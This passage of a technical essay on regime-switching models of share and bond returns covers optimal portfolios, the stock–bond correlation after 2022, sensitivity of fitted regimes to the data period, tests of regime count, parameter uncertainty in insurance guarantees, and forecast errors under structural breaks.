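| Small shares, mean per month | −4.1% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Bonds, mean per month | −1.3% | 0.1% | −0.2% | 1.4% |
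| Large shares, volatility per year | 16% | 11% | 11% | 15% |
| Correlation of large shares and bonds | −0.41 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Average spell, months | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Long-run regime probability | 9% | 40% | 28% | 23% |

A model with one regime gives a correlation of 0.25 between large shares and bonds, which hides the change to a negative correlation in crashes. Guidolin and Timmermann regard that negative correlation as evidence of the regime-switching model's value. In this sample, though, bonds were not a safe holding in a crash, when they lost an average of 1.3% a month relative to cash. The correlation of −0.41 means only that bonds tended to do better than that average when shares did worse than their own average for the crash regime.

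The means also largely explain why shares and bonds are positively correlated overall. Both assets have low means in crashes and high means in recoveries, which accounts for about 60% of their long-run covariance by the formula above.

The published estimates imply an average excess return on large shares of 1.3% a month when the four regime means are weighted by their long-run probabilities, twice the 0.66% in the data. At a maximum of the likelihood, the regime means should average to the sample mean when each is weighted by the time the data spent in that regime. The fitted chain must therefore spend more of its time in good regimes, or less in bad ones, than the market did between 1954 and 1999. The difference hardly affects a forecast for next month, but over thirty years it adds about 240 points to the log return and multiplies the median outcome by more than ten. Guidolin and Timmermann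 used the model for horizons of up to ten years, but anyone projecting further would first have to correct the mean.

### How the best portfolio varies

Guidolin and Timmermann then calculated the best portfolio for a moderately cautious investor, with a relative risk aversion of 5. The investor cannot sell assets short and, in the basic case, never changes the portfolio after buying it. With a single regime, the best mix is 30% large shares and 70% bonds at every horizon. With four regimes, the best mix depends heavily on which regime the market starts in.

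| Regime today | Best portfolio for one month | Best portfolio for ten years (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | All cash | 30% shares, 30% bonds, 40% cash |
| Slow growth | All large shares | Two thirds large shares, the rest bonds and cash |
| Bull | 70% small shares, 30% large | 20% small shares, 50% large, the rest bonds and cash |
| Recovery | All small shares | 40% small shares, 30% large, 30% bonds |

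In the crash regime, shares in large companies have an expected excess return of almost exactly zero over the next month, because a 49% chance of another crash month offsets a 48% chance of a recovery. Over ten years the crash will almost certainly end, so shares become more attractive. In the other three regimes, conditions are likely to get worse, and the best allocation to shares falls as the horizon lengthens. The common advice to hold more shares over longer periods therefore applies only in the crash regime.

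Much of this pattern disappears if the investor can trade every month. The best ten-year plan is then to hold no shares during a crash and almost only shares in the other regimes. The calculation ignores trading costs, which would make such large moves less attractive.

The advice also depends on which variables the model includes. When Guidolin and Timmermann added the dividend yield, the best ten-year portfolio for an investor starting in a crash became about 40% shares and 60% bonds, with no cash. Persistent regimes make shares riskier over long periods, but the dividend yield makes them less risky because a high yield tends to precede higher returns. In the combined model, the regimes matter more for the first year or two, and the dividend yield matters more after that.

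### What it costs to ignore regimes

Guidolin and Timmermann estimate that an investor who uses the single-regime portfolio loses the equivalent of up to 3% a year at short horizons and about 1.3% a year over ten years. Some of the ten-year loss probably comes from the model's high average share return, which makes a portfolio with only 30% in shares look too cautious.

Ang and Bekaert (1999), in *International Asset Allocation with Time-Varying Correlations*, found much smaller losses for an investor who holds only shares. They fitted two regimes to US, British and German share returns. In the version with only US and British shares, US shares are about twice as volatile in the turbulent regime and British shares nearly three times as volatile, and the correlation between US and British shares rises from 0.45 to 0.62. The investor is American, trades every month and knows the current regime.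 Ang and Bekaert calculated how many cents per dollar of wealth would compensate this investor for using one fixed portfolio in both regimes.

For an investor with a risk aversion of 5 who can invest in all three countries, holding a fixed portfolio instead of adjusting it to the regime costs 0.14 cents over one year starting in the turbulent regime and 0.05 cents starting in the normal one. The fixed portfolio is a reasonable compromise between the two regimes, and an investor who can hold only shares cannot avoid a fall in all of them. Holding only US shares would cost far more, at 1.19 and 0.97 cents. More cautious investors lose more, and at a risk aversion of 10, the loss with US and British shares reaches 8.2 cents over five years from a turbulent start.

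Regimes matter more when the investor can hold cash. In a version with US shares, British shares and cash, ignoring regimes and holding only shares costs 2.7 cents over one year if the market starts in the turbulent regime with interest rates near 10%, compared with 0.58 cents when the investor can hold only US and British shares. But only part of the larger figure comes from ignoring regimes, because it also includes the cost of never holding cash. These calculations assume that the average share return is the same in both regimes (measured above the interest rate in the version with cash), because the data could not reject this. The assumption leaves out the main reason for selling shares in Guidolin and Timmermann's model, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results.

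Ang and Bekaert tested regime-based portfolios in a second paper, *How do Regimes Affect Asset Allocation?* (2003), using returns from 1985 to 2000 and re-estimating the models every month from earlier data only. One test used six regional share markets. The other used US shares, ten-year bonds and cash, and the chance of switching regimes depended on the short-term interest rate. The table shows the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by volatility.

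| | Using regimes | Ignoring regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Six share markets | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| US shares, bonds and cash, risk aversion 5 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| US shares, bonds and cash, risk aversion 10 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Ang and Bekaert conclude that regimes are most valuable to investors who can switch to cash. The proportional gains support this, but with a risk aversion of 5 the absolute gain is no larger than the gain from shares alone. The all-share result also depends a good deal on Japan, where shares performed very poorly in those years. The regime strategy held a short position in Japanese shares in bear markets, equal to about half the portfolio in the full-sample estimates.

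In the second test, the investor moves to cash when a bear market arrives and shorts bonds at all times. Bond volatility more than doubles in a bear market, while the average return on bonds stays barely above that of cash. This agrees with Guidolin and Timmermann's finding that bonds gave little protection in a crash. The strategy's benefit depends on bear markets coming when interest rates are high, so that cash pays well. In the crashes of 2008 and 2020, US short-term rates were already low or falling towards zero.

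### Share returns and the level of interest rates

The relationship between share returns and interest rates may have regimes. The American Academy of Actuaries estimated that average share returns are unrelated to the level of interest rates about 60% of the time, lower when rates are higher 30% of the time, and higher when rates are higher 10% of the time. These estimates do not measure the correlation between share and bond returns, which depends on how shares respond when yields change.

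The Academy also sorted the months into ten groups by the three-month Treasury yield. Shares returned an average of 17.6% a year in the lowest group, where yields were below 0.15%, and 0.6% in the highest, where they were above 8.33%. A straight line fitted to all the data implies that average share returns fall by 0.74 percentage points for each one-point rise in interest rates.

The two extreme groups contain little independent evidence, although their results look decisive. Each covers only 6.8 years, so with annual volatility of 15% its average return has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The lowest yields came mostly in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, and the highest mostly in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Each group's estimate depends largely on one episode and one set of Federal Reserve policies. This weakens the case for any fixed rule, including the constant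 average share return that US regulators adopted when they removed the link between share returns and interest rates from their generator.

### The correlation between shares and bonds after 2022

Bond prices fall when yields rise, so the correlation between shares and bonds depends largely on what moves yields. When investors worry mainly about growth, bad news lowers both expected profits and yields, so bonds gain as shares fall. When they worry mainly about inflation, bad news raises yields and tends to lower the prices of both shares and bonds. US shares and government bonds mostly moved together from the 1970s to the late 1990s, and mostly in opposite directions for the following two decades.

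That protection failed in 2022. US inflation reached 9%, and the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero to above 4% within the year. The S&P 500 lost about 18% including dividends, and the broad US bond market lost about 13%. A portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds lost about 16%. Shares and bonds continued to move together for much of 2023 and 2024.

In the two trading days after the US government announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, the S&P 500 fell by more than 10%. Treasury yields also fell, so gains on government bonds offset part of the loss on shares. Over the next week yields rose sharply, and on some days shares and bonds fell together. This quick change is a reason not to treat either sign of the correlation between share and bond returns as permanent.

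An analyst can detect a change in correlation much sooner than a change in average returns. With 36 monthly returns, the standard error of a correlation is at most about 0.17, so a move from −0.3 to +0.5 would be clear within a few years. Predicting how long the new correlation will last is much harder, because half a century of data contains only about two lasting changes of sign.

### The risk of a balanced portfolio

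A joint model fitted to US data from 1990 to 2020 could contain a regime in which shares and bonds are positively correlated, because they were in the 1990s. But the negative-correlation regime began around 2000 and had not clearly ended by 2020, so the best estimate of the chance of leaving it could be close to zero, as with Maitland's inflation model in 1998. A model whose regimes followed volatility instead would assign a negative correlation to turbulent markets, because Treasury bonds gained in the major share falls of 2000–2002, 2008 and early 2020. Either model would simulate few years like 2022, when shares and bonds fell together.

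The effect on risk is easy to calculate for the same 60/40 portfolio, assuming volatilities of 15% for shares and 7% for bonds. The variance of its return, in squared percentage points, is

(0.6 × 15)² + (0.4 × 7)² + 2ρ (0.6 × 15)(0.4 × 7) = 88.8 + 50.4ρ

With a correlation ρ of −0.3, the portfolio's volatility is 8.6% a year. With a correlation of +0.5, it is 10.7%, about a quarter higher, although neither asset has become riskier by itself. If shares return 20 percentage points less than expected in a year, a correlation of −0.3 implies that bonds will return about 3 points more than expected and the portfolio about 11 points less. A correlation of +0.5 implies that bonds will return almost 5 points less than expected and the portfolio about 14 points less.

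If the higher correlation lasts for thirty years and average returns stay the same, the standard deviation of the cumulative log return rises from 47 to 58 points. The fifth percentile of the final value is then about 17% lower than the model forecast.

The same sample would also make the average bond return look too high. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 8% to 1% between 1990 and 2020, which added about 1.6 points a year to the return of a bond fund that gains 7% for each one-point fall in yields. This gain cannot be repeated from a starting yield of 1%. If a portfolio holds 40% in bonds, a forecast that includes the gain overstates its log return by about 19 points over thirty years. Removing the gain lowers the fifth percentile by a further amount roughly equal to the effect of the change in correlation.

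## How much the fitted regimes depend on the data period

The choice of data period can change a model's regimes as well as its averages. Hardy's S&P 500 estimates, as reported in Risks and Rewards, use data from 1956 to 1999. In 2023 the American Academy of Actuaries fitted the same two-regime model to returns from March 1957 to December 2022. The Academy's sample includes nearly all of Hardy's and adds 23 years, but the turbulent regimes in the two fits look quite different.

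| | Hardy, 1956–1999 | Academy, 1957–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm mean per month | 1.26% | 1.38% |
| Turbulent mean per month | −1.85% | −0.06% |
| Calm volatility per year | 12.1% | 9.9% |
| Turbulent volatility per year | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Monthly chance of leaving calm | 0.04 | 0.065 |
| Monthly chance of leaving turbulence | 0.38 | 0.103 |
| Average turbulent spell | 2.6 months | 9.7 months |
| Long-run probability of turbulence | 9.5% | 38.5% |
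| Volatility of a single month, annualized | 14.4% | 14.9% |
| Long-run volatility per year | 15.3% | 16.7% |

In Hardy's fit, turbulent periods are brief, and shares fall by almost 2% a month during them. In the Academy's fit, turbulent periods are long and take up nearly two fifths of the time. Volatility is fairly high during them, and shares do not gain.

One-month volatility hardly differs, but long-run volatility is higher in the Academy's fit because its regimes last longer. The persistence λ rises from 0.58 to 0.83, and the multiplier for clustering in the long-run variance from 3.8 to 10.9. The larger multiplier more than offsets the smaller gap between the two regime means.

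For the earlier ten-year guarantee on a $100 premium, using the Academy's regimes but keeping Hardy's overall mean raises the chance of a claim from 4.3% to about 5.8% and CTE 70 from $2.70 to about $4.10. Using the Academy's lower mean as well raises the chance of a claim to nearly 10%.

The Academy's fit implies more risk than Hardy's over a decade, but less risk of a crash in any one month. Hardy's fit implies a month like October 2008 about once in 65 years, while the Academy's implies one about once in 280 years, even though the Academy's data include that month. Monthly returns have a kurtosis of 4.4 in the Academy's simulations and 5.3 in its data.

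### Did the market change?

New data can explain only part of the difference. The Academy's 38.5% share is about 304 of its 790 months, and Hardy's 9.5% is about 50 of 528. If Hardy's classification of the earlier months still held, about 254 of the 276 months since 1999 would have to be turbulent. But those years include long calm periods in the mid-2000s and the 2010s. Many months before 2000 must therefore be turbulent under the Academy's fit but calm under Hardy's.

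A fit to an intermediate period suggests that the estimates changed in steps. *Model Selection and Averaging in Financial Risk Management* (Hartman and Groendyke, 2013) used S&P 500 returns from February 1956 to October 2010. Hartman and Heaton fitted the two-regime model to Canadian returns for almost the same period, so their estimates can be compared with Hardy's original Canadian estimates.

| | Average turbulent spell | Long-run probability of turbulence |
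|---|---|---|
| US, to 1999 (Hardy) | 2.6 months | 9.5% |
| US, to 2010 (Hartman and Groendyke) | 7.0 months | 24% |
| US, to 2022 (Academy) | 9.7 months | 38.5% |
| Canada, original fit (Hardy) | 4.8 months | 15% |
| Canada, to 2010 (Hartman and Heaton) | 6.6 months | 18% |

The Canadian estimates changed much less, although Canadian shares also fell heavily after 2000 and in 2008. The difference may be partly due to method, since the later Canadian figures are Bayesian estimates. Still, the 2.6-month spell in Hardy's US fit is the outlier in this table. Till, Hardy and Freeland's 2009 fit for the S&P 500 also had longer spells, about five months.

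### Imprecise estimates and rival peaks

Sampling error is unlikely to explain why the Academy's estimate of the chance of leaving turbulence (0.103) is so far below Hardy's first estimate (0.38), if both fits divide the months in roughly the same way. The gap is about four standard errors, using the standard error of 0.07 that would apply to Hardy's estimate if the regimes were known. Because the samples overlap, the two estimates would typically differ by only about 0.6 of that standard error if the market had not changed (the square root of 1 − 528/790).

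But the data do not clearly determine that division. Hartman and Groendyke fitted several other models to the same 657 months. When they replaced the lognormal distribution in both regimes with a gamma distribution, which has almost the same shape here, the average turbulent spell rose from 7.0 to 8.4 months. When they used a gamma distribution for calm months and a Weibull distribution, which has a longer left tail, for turbulent months, the average spell was 14.5 months. In the Academy's data, adding the drawdown effect shortened the average spell from 9.7 to 5.7 months and lowered the long-run probability of turbulence from 38.5% to 25%.

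Campbell (2002), in *Specification Testing and Semiparametric Estimation of Regime Switching Models*, showed that if an analyst wrongly assumes a normal distribution within each regime, the estimates may not approach the true parameters even with unlimited data. Ordinary estimates of a mean or variance do not have this problem, but in a regime-switching model the assumed distribution also affects which months the filter assigns to each regime.

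The remaining possibility is that one of the searches stopped at a local maximum. The Academy's letter prints a log likelihood of 1,413 for the two-regime model and 1,418 for the plain lognormal, which at first looks like evidence of this. At the true maxima, the two-regime model must fit at least as well as the lognormal, because the lognormal is the special case in which both regimes have the same mean and volatility.

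The error is almost certainly in the lognormal figure. For a normal distribution fitted to n monthly log returns, the maximum log likelihood is

log L = −(n/2) [ln(2πσ²) + 1]

With 790 months and the printed volatility of 14.835% a year, or 4.28% a month, this gives a log likelihood of 1,368. The letter also prints 1,418 for the older regulatory generator, so somebody probably copied that number into the wrong column. With the correction, the second regime improves the log likelihood by 45.

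This removes the apparent contradiction but doesn't show that the Academy found the global maximum. The fit's two regime means, weighted by their long-run probabilities, average to the sample mean of 0.83% a month, as they should, but that would usually be true at a lower local maximum too.

Hartman and Heaton's three-regime fit suggests why there could be rival peaks. Its regimes have volatilities of about 24%, 14% and 8% a year, and its transition probabilities imply that the market spends roughly 10%, 58% and 33% of the time in them. The most volatile regime takes up almost the same share of time as Hardy's turbulent one, and merging the other two gives a volatility of about 12.4%, close to the 12.1% of Hardy's calm regime. The match is incomplete, because the most volatile regime lasts about eight months on average, compared with 2.6 months for Hardy's turbulent regime. The Academy's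 turbulent share of 38.5% is too large for the most volatile regime alone, so the Academy's fit seems to divide the middle regime between calm and turbulence.

If volatility has three or more levels, a two-regime model has to merge some of them, and it can reasonably do so in more than one way. The Academy's other results also suggest more than two levels. Its log volatility model, which lets volatility take any value within a range, has a log likelihood of 1,447, which is 34 higher than the two-regime model's.

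The most likely explanation is therefore that long volatile periods after 2000 made longer turbulent spells fit better, and the search then converged on a different division of the whole history into regimes. An analyst could test this by running the search on both samples from the same set of starting values, then comparing the likelihoods of the two divisions in each sample.

### Testing the number of regimes

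The usual test of whether a second regime is needed would be a likelihood ratio test. It doubles the gain in log likelihood and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, which describes the gains that extra parameters produce by chance. For the Academy's data the doubled gain is 90, and the usual 5% threshold with four extra parameters is 9.5.

Hamilton explains why that threshold is wrong here. If there is only one regime, the two fitted regimes have the same true mean and volatility, so the transition probabilities don't affect the likelihood. Their estimates therefore don't approach any true value as the sample grows, which breaks an assumption behind the chi-squared distribution. Fitting the second regime amounts to trying many divisions of the months and keeping the one that fits the noise best, so chance alone can improve the fit by more than the usual table allows.

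Boldin emphasizes a further difficulty. Where the regimes are identical, the matrix of second derivatives of the likelihood is singular, so the likelihood is flat in some direction to a second-order approximation. The usual test assumes that the likelihood curves downward in every direction. The same problems affect a test of two regimes against three.

Econometricians have proposed several replacements. Bruce Hansen's 1992 test allows for the unidentified transition probabilities, although Boldin objects that it does not solve the singular matrix problem. Garcia worked out the distribution of the likelihood ratio itself in *Asymptotic Null Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test in Markov Switching Models*. According to Hamilton, both can be complicated to apply to larger models. Later tests by Cho and White, and by Carter and Steigerwald, simplify the problem by ignoring the order of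 the regimes and testing only for a mixture.

A 2014 test by Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger requires fitting only the model without switching. It checks whether the errors of that model have the pattern that persistent regimes would leave. For a test of switching in the mean, let eₜ be the month's return minus the overall mean, divided by the overall volatility σ. The central quantity is then

γₜ = [eₜ² − 1 + 2 Σₛ₍ₛ<ₜ₎ ρᵗ⁻ˢ eₜeₛ] / σ²

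where ρ is a trial value for the persistence of the regimes. The analyst removes the part of γₜ that a different constant mean or variance could explain, tries a range of values for ρ and keeps the strongest result. To judge that result, the analyst simulates many series without switching and applies the same procedure to each.

The adjustment removes the eₜ² − 1 term, so the test then measures only whether surprises are correlated with earlier surprises. That correlation is almost zero in monthly share returns, so this version would probably fail to detect regimes like Hardy's. A test for switching in the variance, which compares squared surprises, would have a better chance of detecting them.

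Many analysts avoid formal tests and use an information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is the number of parameters times ln n, minus twice the log likelihood. As Hamilton points out, the usual justification for it relies on the same conditions that fail for the likelihood ratio test. Smith, Naik and Tsai designed a criterion specifically for regime-switching regressions:

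MSC = −2 log L + Σᵢ Tᵢ(Tᵢ + Nk) / (Tᵢ − Nk − 2)

Here N is the number of regimes, k is the number of regression coefficients in each, and Tᵢ is the expected number of months in regime i. The formula penalizes very rare regimes more heavily. In a two-regime model with only a mean to estimate in each regime, a regime that covers 300 months adds its number of months plus about 6 points to the penalty, while a regime that covers 10 months adds its number of months plus 10 points.

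With the corrected lognormal figure, this criterion favours two regimes over one by about 82 points in the Academy's data, and BIC favours two by about 63. The evidence against a single regime is strong enough that the choice of method hardly matters.

Choosing between two and three regimes is harder. For the S&P 500 data to 1999, BIC favoured two regimes, while the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters less, favoured three. Hartman and Heaton updated the data to October 2010 and used a Bayesian method that does not fix the number of regimes in advance. For the S&P 500, the probability was 56% for three regimes, 31% for four and almost zero for two. For Canadian shares, the probability of two regimes was 63%.

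Their simulations make these results harder to interpret. They generated 100 series of 1,000 months from Hardy's two-regime Canadian estimates and applied the same method. On average, it assigned a probability of 21% to two regimes, the correct number, and 65% to one. Yet with 657 months of actual Canadian returns, it assigned almost no probability to one regime. Real returns may have stronger volatility clustering than the fitted model produces, or the method may have been sensitive to settings that suited one set of data better than the other.

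Hartman and Groendyke found that the number of regimes their method preferred was sensitive to their prior assumptions. They assumed that every value of a parameter within a given range was equally plausible before seeing the data. Widening the range penalized larger models more and could change the preferred number of regimes from three to two, but no reasonable range favoured a single regime.

### Boldin's check of Hamilton's model

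Hamilton's model of US output also had rival solutions. Boldin refitted the same model to revised figures for 1952 to 1984 and found three peaks in the likelihood.

| | Closest to Hamilton's estimates | Second peak | Third peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per quarter, low regime | −0.31% | −1.57% | −2.09% |
| Growth per quarter, high regime | 1.14% | 0.85% | 0.81% |
| Chance that the low regime continues | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0 |
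| Log likelihood | −177.7 | −175.6 | −175.6 |

At the first peak, the low regime represents recessions that last about a year. At the other two, it is a sudden, deep drop that usually ends after one quarter, and both fit the data slightly better than the first. When Boldin extended the data to 1994, these two peaks remained, but the one near Hamilton's estimates disappeared. At one of the remaining peaks, the low regime had a probability above 50% in only three quarters of the longer sample, in 1958, 1974 and 1980.

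As with the two fits for shares, one solution describes brief, severe episodes and the other longer, milder ones, and a moderate change in the data can change which one fits better. For output, economists can compare the solutions with the official recession dates, which support the longer episodes. Boldin used those dates as a guide but not as a formal test, reasoning that if they were simply correct, nobody would need to infer the regimes.

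Boldin found two ways to make the estimates more stable. The simpler one dropped Hamilton's autoregressive terms, let volatility differ between regimes and required each regime to last at least two quarters. Boldin could find only one peak in this model's likelihood, with growth of −0.35% and 0.99% a quarter in the two regimes, but the model fitted worse. Hamilton's later two-regime model also has no autoregressive terms, which may partly explain its good record in identifying recessions.

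The other solution added a third regime for the rapid recovery after a recession. Growth averaged −0.48% a quarter in recessions, 1.70% in recoveries and 0.66% in normal expansions. The estimates changed only moderately across four sample periods.

| Data period | Recession | Recovery | Normal expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–1984 | −0.28% | 1.66% | 0.85% |
| 1960–1989 | −0.59% | 1.81% | 0.58% |
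| 1960–1994 | −0.51% | 1.83% | 0.59% |
| 1952–1994 | −0.48% | 1.70% | 0.66% |

However, Boldin obtained this stability partly by restricting the model. The regimes had to follow one another in a fixed order, and the chance of leaving a normal expansion had to be constant after the second quarter. Even with these restrictions, another peak of the likelihood fitted better, but Boldin rejected it because some of its volatilities were implausibly low. Boldin describes the work as a search for a specification that gives plausible business cycles. The model is therefore useful for describing recessions, but its stability is weaker evidence that the economy has three regimes.

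### Parameter uncertainty in the cost of a guarantee

An insurer would need decades of new data to check its estimates, but it can include their uncertainty in the forecast. *Bayesian Risk Management for Equity-Linked Insurance* (Hardy, 2002) shows how to do this for the two-regime model. Each simulated path uses new parameters drawn from the posterior distribution, which produces a predictive distribution of losses.

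Most of the effect on a long guarantee probably comes from the mean. In Hardy's original fit, the ten-year log return has a standard deviation of 48 points, and its estimated mean has a standard error of 23 points. Because the two sources of variation are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(48² + 23²), or about 53. The larger standard deviation raises the chance of a claim on the $100 guarantee to about 5.8% and CTE 70 to about $4.00. Replacing Hardy's regimes with the Academy's happens to produce almost the same increases.

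Ignoring this uncertainty also makes capital less safe than it appears. *Parameter Uncertainty* (Hartman, Richardson and Bateman, 2017) reviews research by Gerrard and Tsanakas on companies that set capital at a percentile of an estimated loss distribution. Losses are more likely to exceed the capital than the company intended, so it must either choose a more extreme percentile or use a predictive distribution.

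Error in the estimated mean matters more over longer horizons. Suppose an insurer protects itself against all but the worst 1% of index returns, using a normal approximation and treating Hardy's mean as exact. Once the error in the mean is included, the chance of a return worse than the insurer prepared for is about 1.8% over ten years and 3.6% over thirty.

Hedging makes the insurer less dependent on the estimated mean, because the cost of a hedge depends mainly on volatility. This probably explains why Till, Hardy and Freeland found that parameter uncertainty had only a small effect on the expected cost of hedging.

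A predictive distribution can still be too narrow if the sampler explores only one way of dividing the months into regimes. An insurer that kept to Hardy's division in 2000 would have given almost no probability to a 10.3% chance of leaving the turbulent regime, which the Academy later estimated. Redrawing the regimes should widen the range, but a Gibbs sampler that starts near one peak of the posterior distribution may take a very long time to reach another, and its output can look stable in the meantime. Analysts can check for this by starting several runs from very different divisions of the data.

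### Averaging over models

Model averaging extends the same idea to uncertainty about the model itself. The analyst gives each candidate model a probability based on how well it fits the data, then simulates paths from the models in those proportions.

Hartman and Groendyke first tested whether common criteria could identify which of nine models, six with two regimes and three with one, had generated a simulated series. Even with 1,000 months of data, the criteria identified the correct model less than 65% of the time for seven of the nine. Most of the mistakes were between gamma and lognormal versions, which are so similar that choosing the wrong one would make little difference. All the methods were good at distinguishing one-regime models from two-regime models.

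They then compared the lognormal model, regime-switching models with two to five regimes, a GARCH model and a group of stochastic volatility models on the actual S&P 500 returns. The GARCH model had a probability of 91%, the three-regime model 6.5% and the two-regime model 0.4%. Out of 10,000 simulated paths, about 9,100 would therefore come from the GARCH model and 40 from the two-regime model.

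To see how model averaging affects a guarantee, Hartman and Groendyke priced a return-of-premium option with terms of up to 40 months. Averaging over all the models gave lower 95th and 99th percentiles of the cost than the GARCH model alone, because the regime-switching models had thinner tails. In another test, they averaged over 30 stochastic volatility models that differed only in how fat their tails were. The model that the standard criteria would have selected had a probability of only 11%. Averaging hardly changed the mean cost but greatly changed the tail percentiles, and the selected model alone would have given too low a capital requirement. Model averaging can therefore raise or lower the capital requirement, so it does not serve as a safety margin.

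A regime-switching model's probabilities also depend on the market. Yoo, Ko and Kwon (2015) compared lognormal, regime-switching and stochastic log volatility models using Korean share returns in *On the Bayesian Risk Evaluation of Minimum Guarantees in Variable Annuities*. They concluded that regime-switching models best described the long-term behaviour of the Korean market, and that the choice of model could significantly change reserves and capital.

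For guarantees lasting decades, the main weakness is that the model probabilities come from monthly returns, which are a poor guide to the worst twenty-year outcomes. In the Academy's data, the drawdown model's log likelihood is 8 points higher than the ordinary two-regime model's, but BIC's penalty for two extra parameters reduces that advantage to 1.3. With equal prior probabilities, the drawdown model then has a probability of about 79%. The remaining 21% of paths would come from the ordinary model and would include most of the very bad outcomes, so a modest change in the monthly fit could have a large effect on the capital requirement.

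## What happens to a forecast when a new regime arrives

Posterior sampling and model averaging widen a forecast, but every simulated path still comes from a process fitted to the past. A structural break takes the market outside that process. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, point out that whether a change counts as a break depends on the model as much as on the market. A fall in the average of a series is a break for a model with a constant average, but not for one that already includes the fall as a step. Hardy's two-regime model allows for moves from calm to turbulence, so a break would have to change one of its six parameters or add a regime.

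### What the filter does with data it has no regime for

Four kinds of change lie outside the fitted model: new transition probabilities, a new mean or volatility within a known regime, a regime that has never occurred, and a slow drift in the parameters. Hamilton's filter responds to all of them by dividing probability among the known regimes. Because these probabilities always add up to one, they show only which regime fits a return better, not whether either fits well. When a return fits both regimes badly, the filter still assigns it to the one that fits better.

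Suppose the monthly chance of leaving turbulence falls from 38% to 23%, so that the average turbulent spell lasts 4.3 months instead of 2.6. The filter still identifies turbulent months fairly well, because the distribution of returns within each regime has not changed. But after each turbulent month it predicts a 62% chance of another, when the true chance is now 77%. The share of time in turbulence rises from 9.5% to 14.8%, which lowers the average return by about two percentage points a year.

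The average would fall by the same amount if the calm regime's mean dropped from 1.26% to 1.08% a month. This drop would hardly affect the filter, because it is a twentieth of the calm regime's monthly volatility. It would raise the odds of turbulence by about 1% in a typical calm month.

A change in volatility has more effect, but a misleading one. If volatility in the calm regime rises from 12.1% to 16% a year, the share of calm months with returns that are more likely under the turbulent regime rises from 15% to about 27%. The filter therefore shows frequent short bouts of turbulence. Because the turbulent regime has a negative mean return, the forecast for the next month falls even though the true average return has not changed.

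The filter usually classifies a regime that has never occurred before as turbulence, because the turbulent regime has the wider distribution. For example, a monthly log return of −25% is more than three standard deviations below even the turbulent mean, and the model implies a return that low about once in 900 years. Yet the filtered probability of turbulence is almost exactly 100%. The evidence that something is wrong is the return's very low density under the whole model, which the filter divides by to get that probability.

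The exception is a new regime with ordinary volatility. In a long stagnation, for example, returns might average −0.5% a month with the calm regime's volatility of 3.5%. By a rough calculation, the filtered probability of turbulence would average about 9%, very close to its long-run value. The model would forecast a gain of about 1% each month, which would be about 1.5 points too high on average. After about two years, the average forecast error would be two standard errors from zero, but the regime probabilities would look normal for as long as the stagnation lasted.

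A slow drift is even harder to detect. If the average annual return falls by a total of two percentage points over three decades, the monthly mean falls by less than a thousandth of a percentage point each month. The regime probabilities depend almost entirely on the last few months of returns, so they cannot accumulate small shortfalls over many years.

### The return to the old average

Whatever probabilities the filter produces, they have little influence on a long forecast. Hamilton gives the expected value h periods ahead, which in the notation used here is

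E(yₜ₊ₕ | data to t) = μ̄ + λʰ Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄) Pr(sₜ = i | data to t)

where μ̄ is the long-run average of the fitted model, 0.96% a month for Hardy's. Today's regime affects only the second term, which has almost vanished after a year. Even if turbulence is certain today, the expected return is −0.67% for next month but already 0.86% for the sixth. In a stagnation that has already lasted twenty years, the model would still forecast 0.96% a month for nearly all of the next thirty.

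Re-estimating the parameters does move μ̄, though slowly. If an analyst has 44 years of data from before a fall in the mean and ten years from after it, the estimated average has moved by 10/54, or 19%, of the true change. Qiu (2026), in *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks*, proves a related result for investors who track an average return with a filter that assumes it changes only gradually. Their estimate stays biased for many periods after a break, and for longer the less change the filter allows. Qiu measures the problem each month as

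Δₜ = log [density under a model with breaks / density under the stable model]

using the densities that the two models gave to the month's return in advance. A large positive value means that the return was much less surprising under the model with breaks. This makes use of the information that the regime probabilities leave out, but it requires a second model to compare with.

### How the error grows

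Suppose that the average log return falls by δ a year just after the forecast is made, and everything else stays the same. Over h years the cumulative return is then lower by hδ on average. The ordinary dispersion of the cumulative return is σ√h, where σ is the annual volatility. Dividing one by the other gives the error in standard deviations:

hδ / (σ√h) = (δ/σ) √h

With δ = 2% and σ = 15%, this is 0.13 after one year and 0.73 after thirty.

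| Years | Error from the lower mean | Ordinary standard deviation | Error in standard deviations | Chance of a result below the forecast's 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 15 points | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 20 points | 47 points | 0.42 | 11% |
| 20 | 40 points | 67 points | 0.60 | 15% |
| 30 | 60 points | 82 points | 0.73 | 18% |

The last column assumes normal log returns. If an insurer set its limit at the worst 5% of forecast thirty-year outcomes, the true chance of a worse outcome would be 18%. If it set the limit at the worst 1%, the true chance would be 5.5%. The median value of the investment after thirty years would be 45% below the forecast.

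The timing of the change also matters. If the mean falls by two points halfway through the thirty years, or drifts down by that amount steadily over the whole period, the cumulative error is 30 points (0.37 standard deviations) instead of 60. After the drift, however, a new forecast made in year thirty from the old parameters would start with the full error of two points a year.

Unlike a change in the mean, a change in volatility has the same relative effect at every horizon. If volatility rises from 15% to 18%, the forecast's standard deviation is about 17% too small, and the chance of an outcome below the forecast's 5th percentile is 8.5%, whether the forecast covers one year or thirty. This error is more serious than the two-point fall in the mean at one year, but less serious by ten years.

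### How long the change takes to detect

Suppose an analyst knows the old mean exactly and wants to tell from new data whether it has fallen. The average of n years of returns has a standard error of σ/√n. For the fall to equal two standard errors, n must be

n = (2σ/δ)² = (2 × 15 / 2)² = 225 years

Using monthly or daily returns instead of yearly ones does not help, because the precision of an average log return depends on how many years the data cover. The analyst also has to estimate the old mean. With 44 years of earlier data, its standard error is 2.3 points a year, which is larger than the fall in the mean. So however many years of new data arrive, the expected difference between the two averages stays below one standard error.

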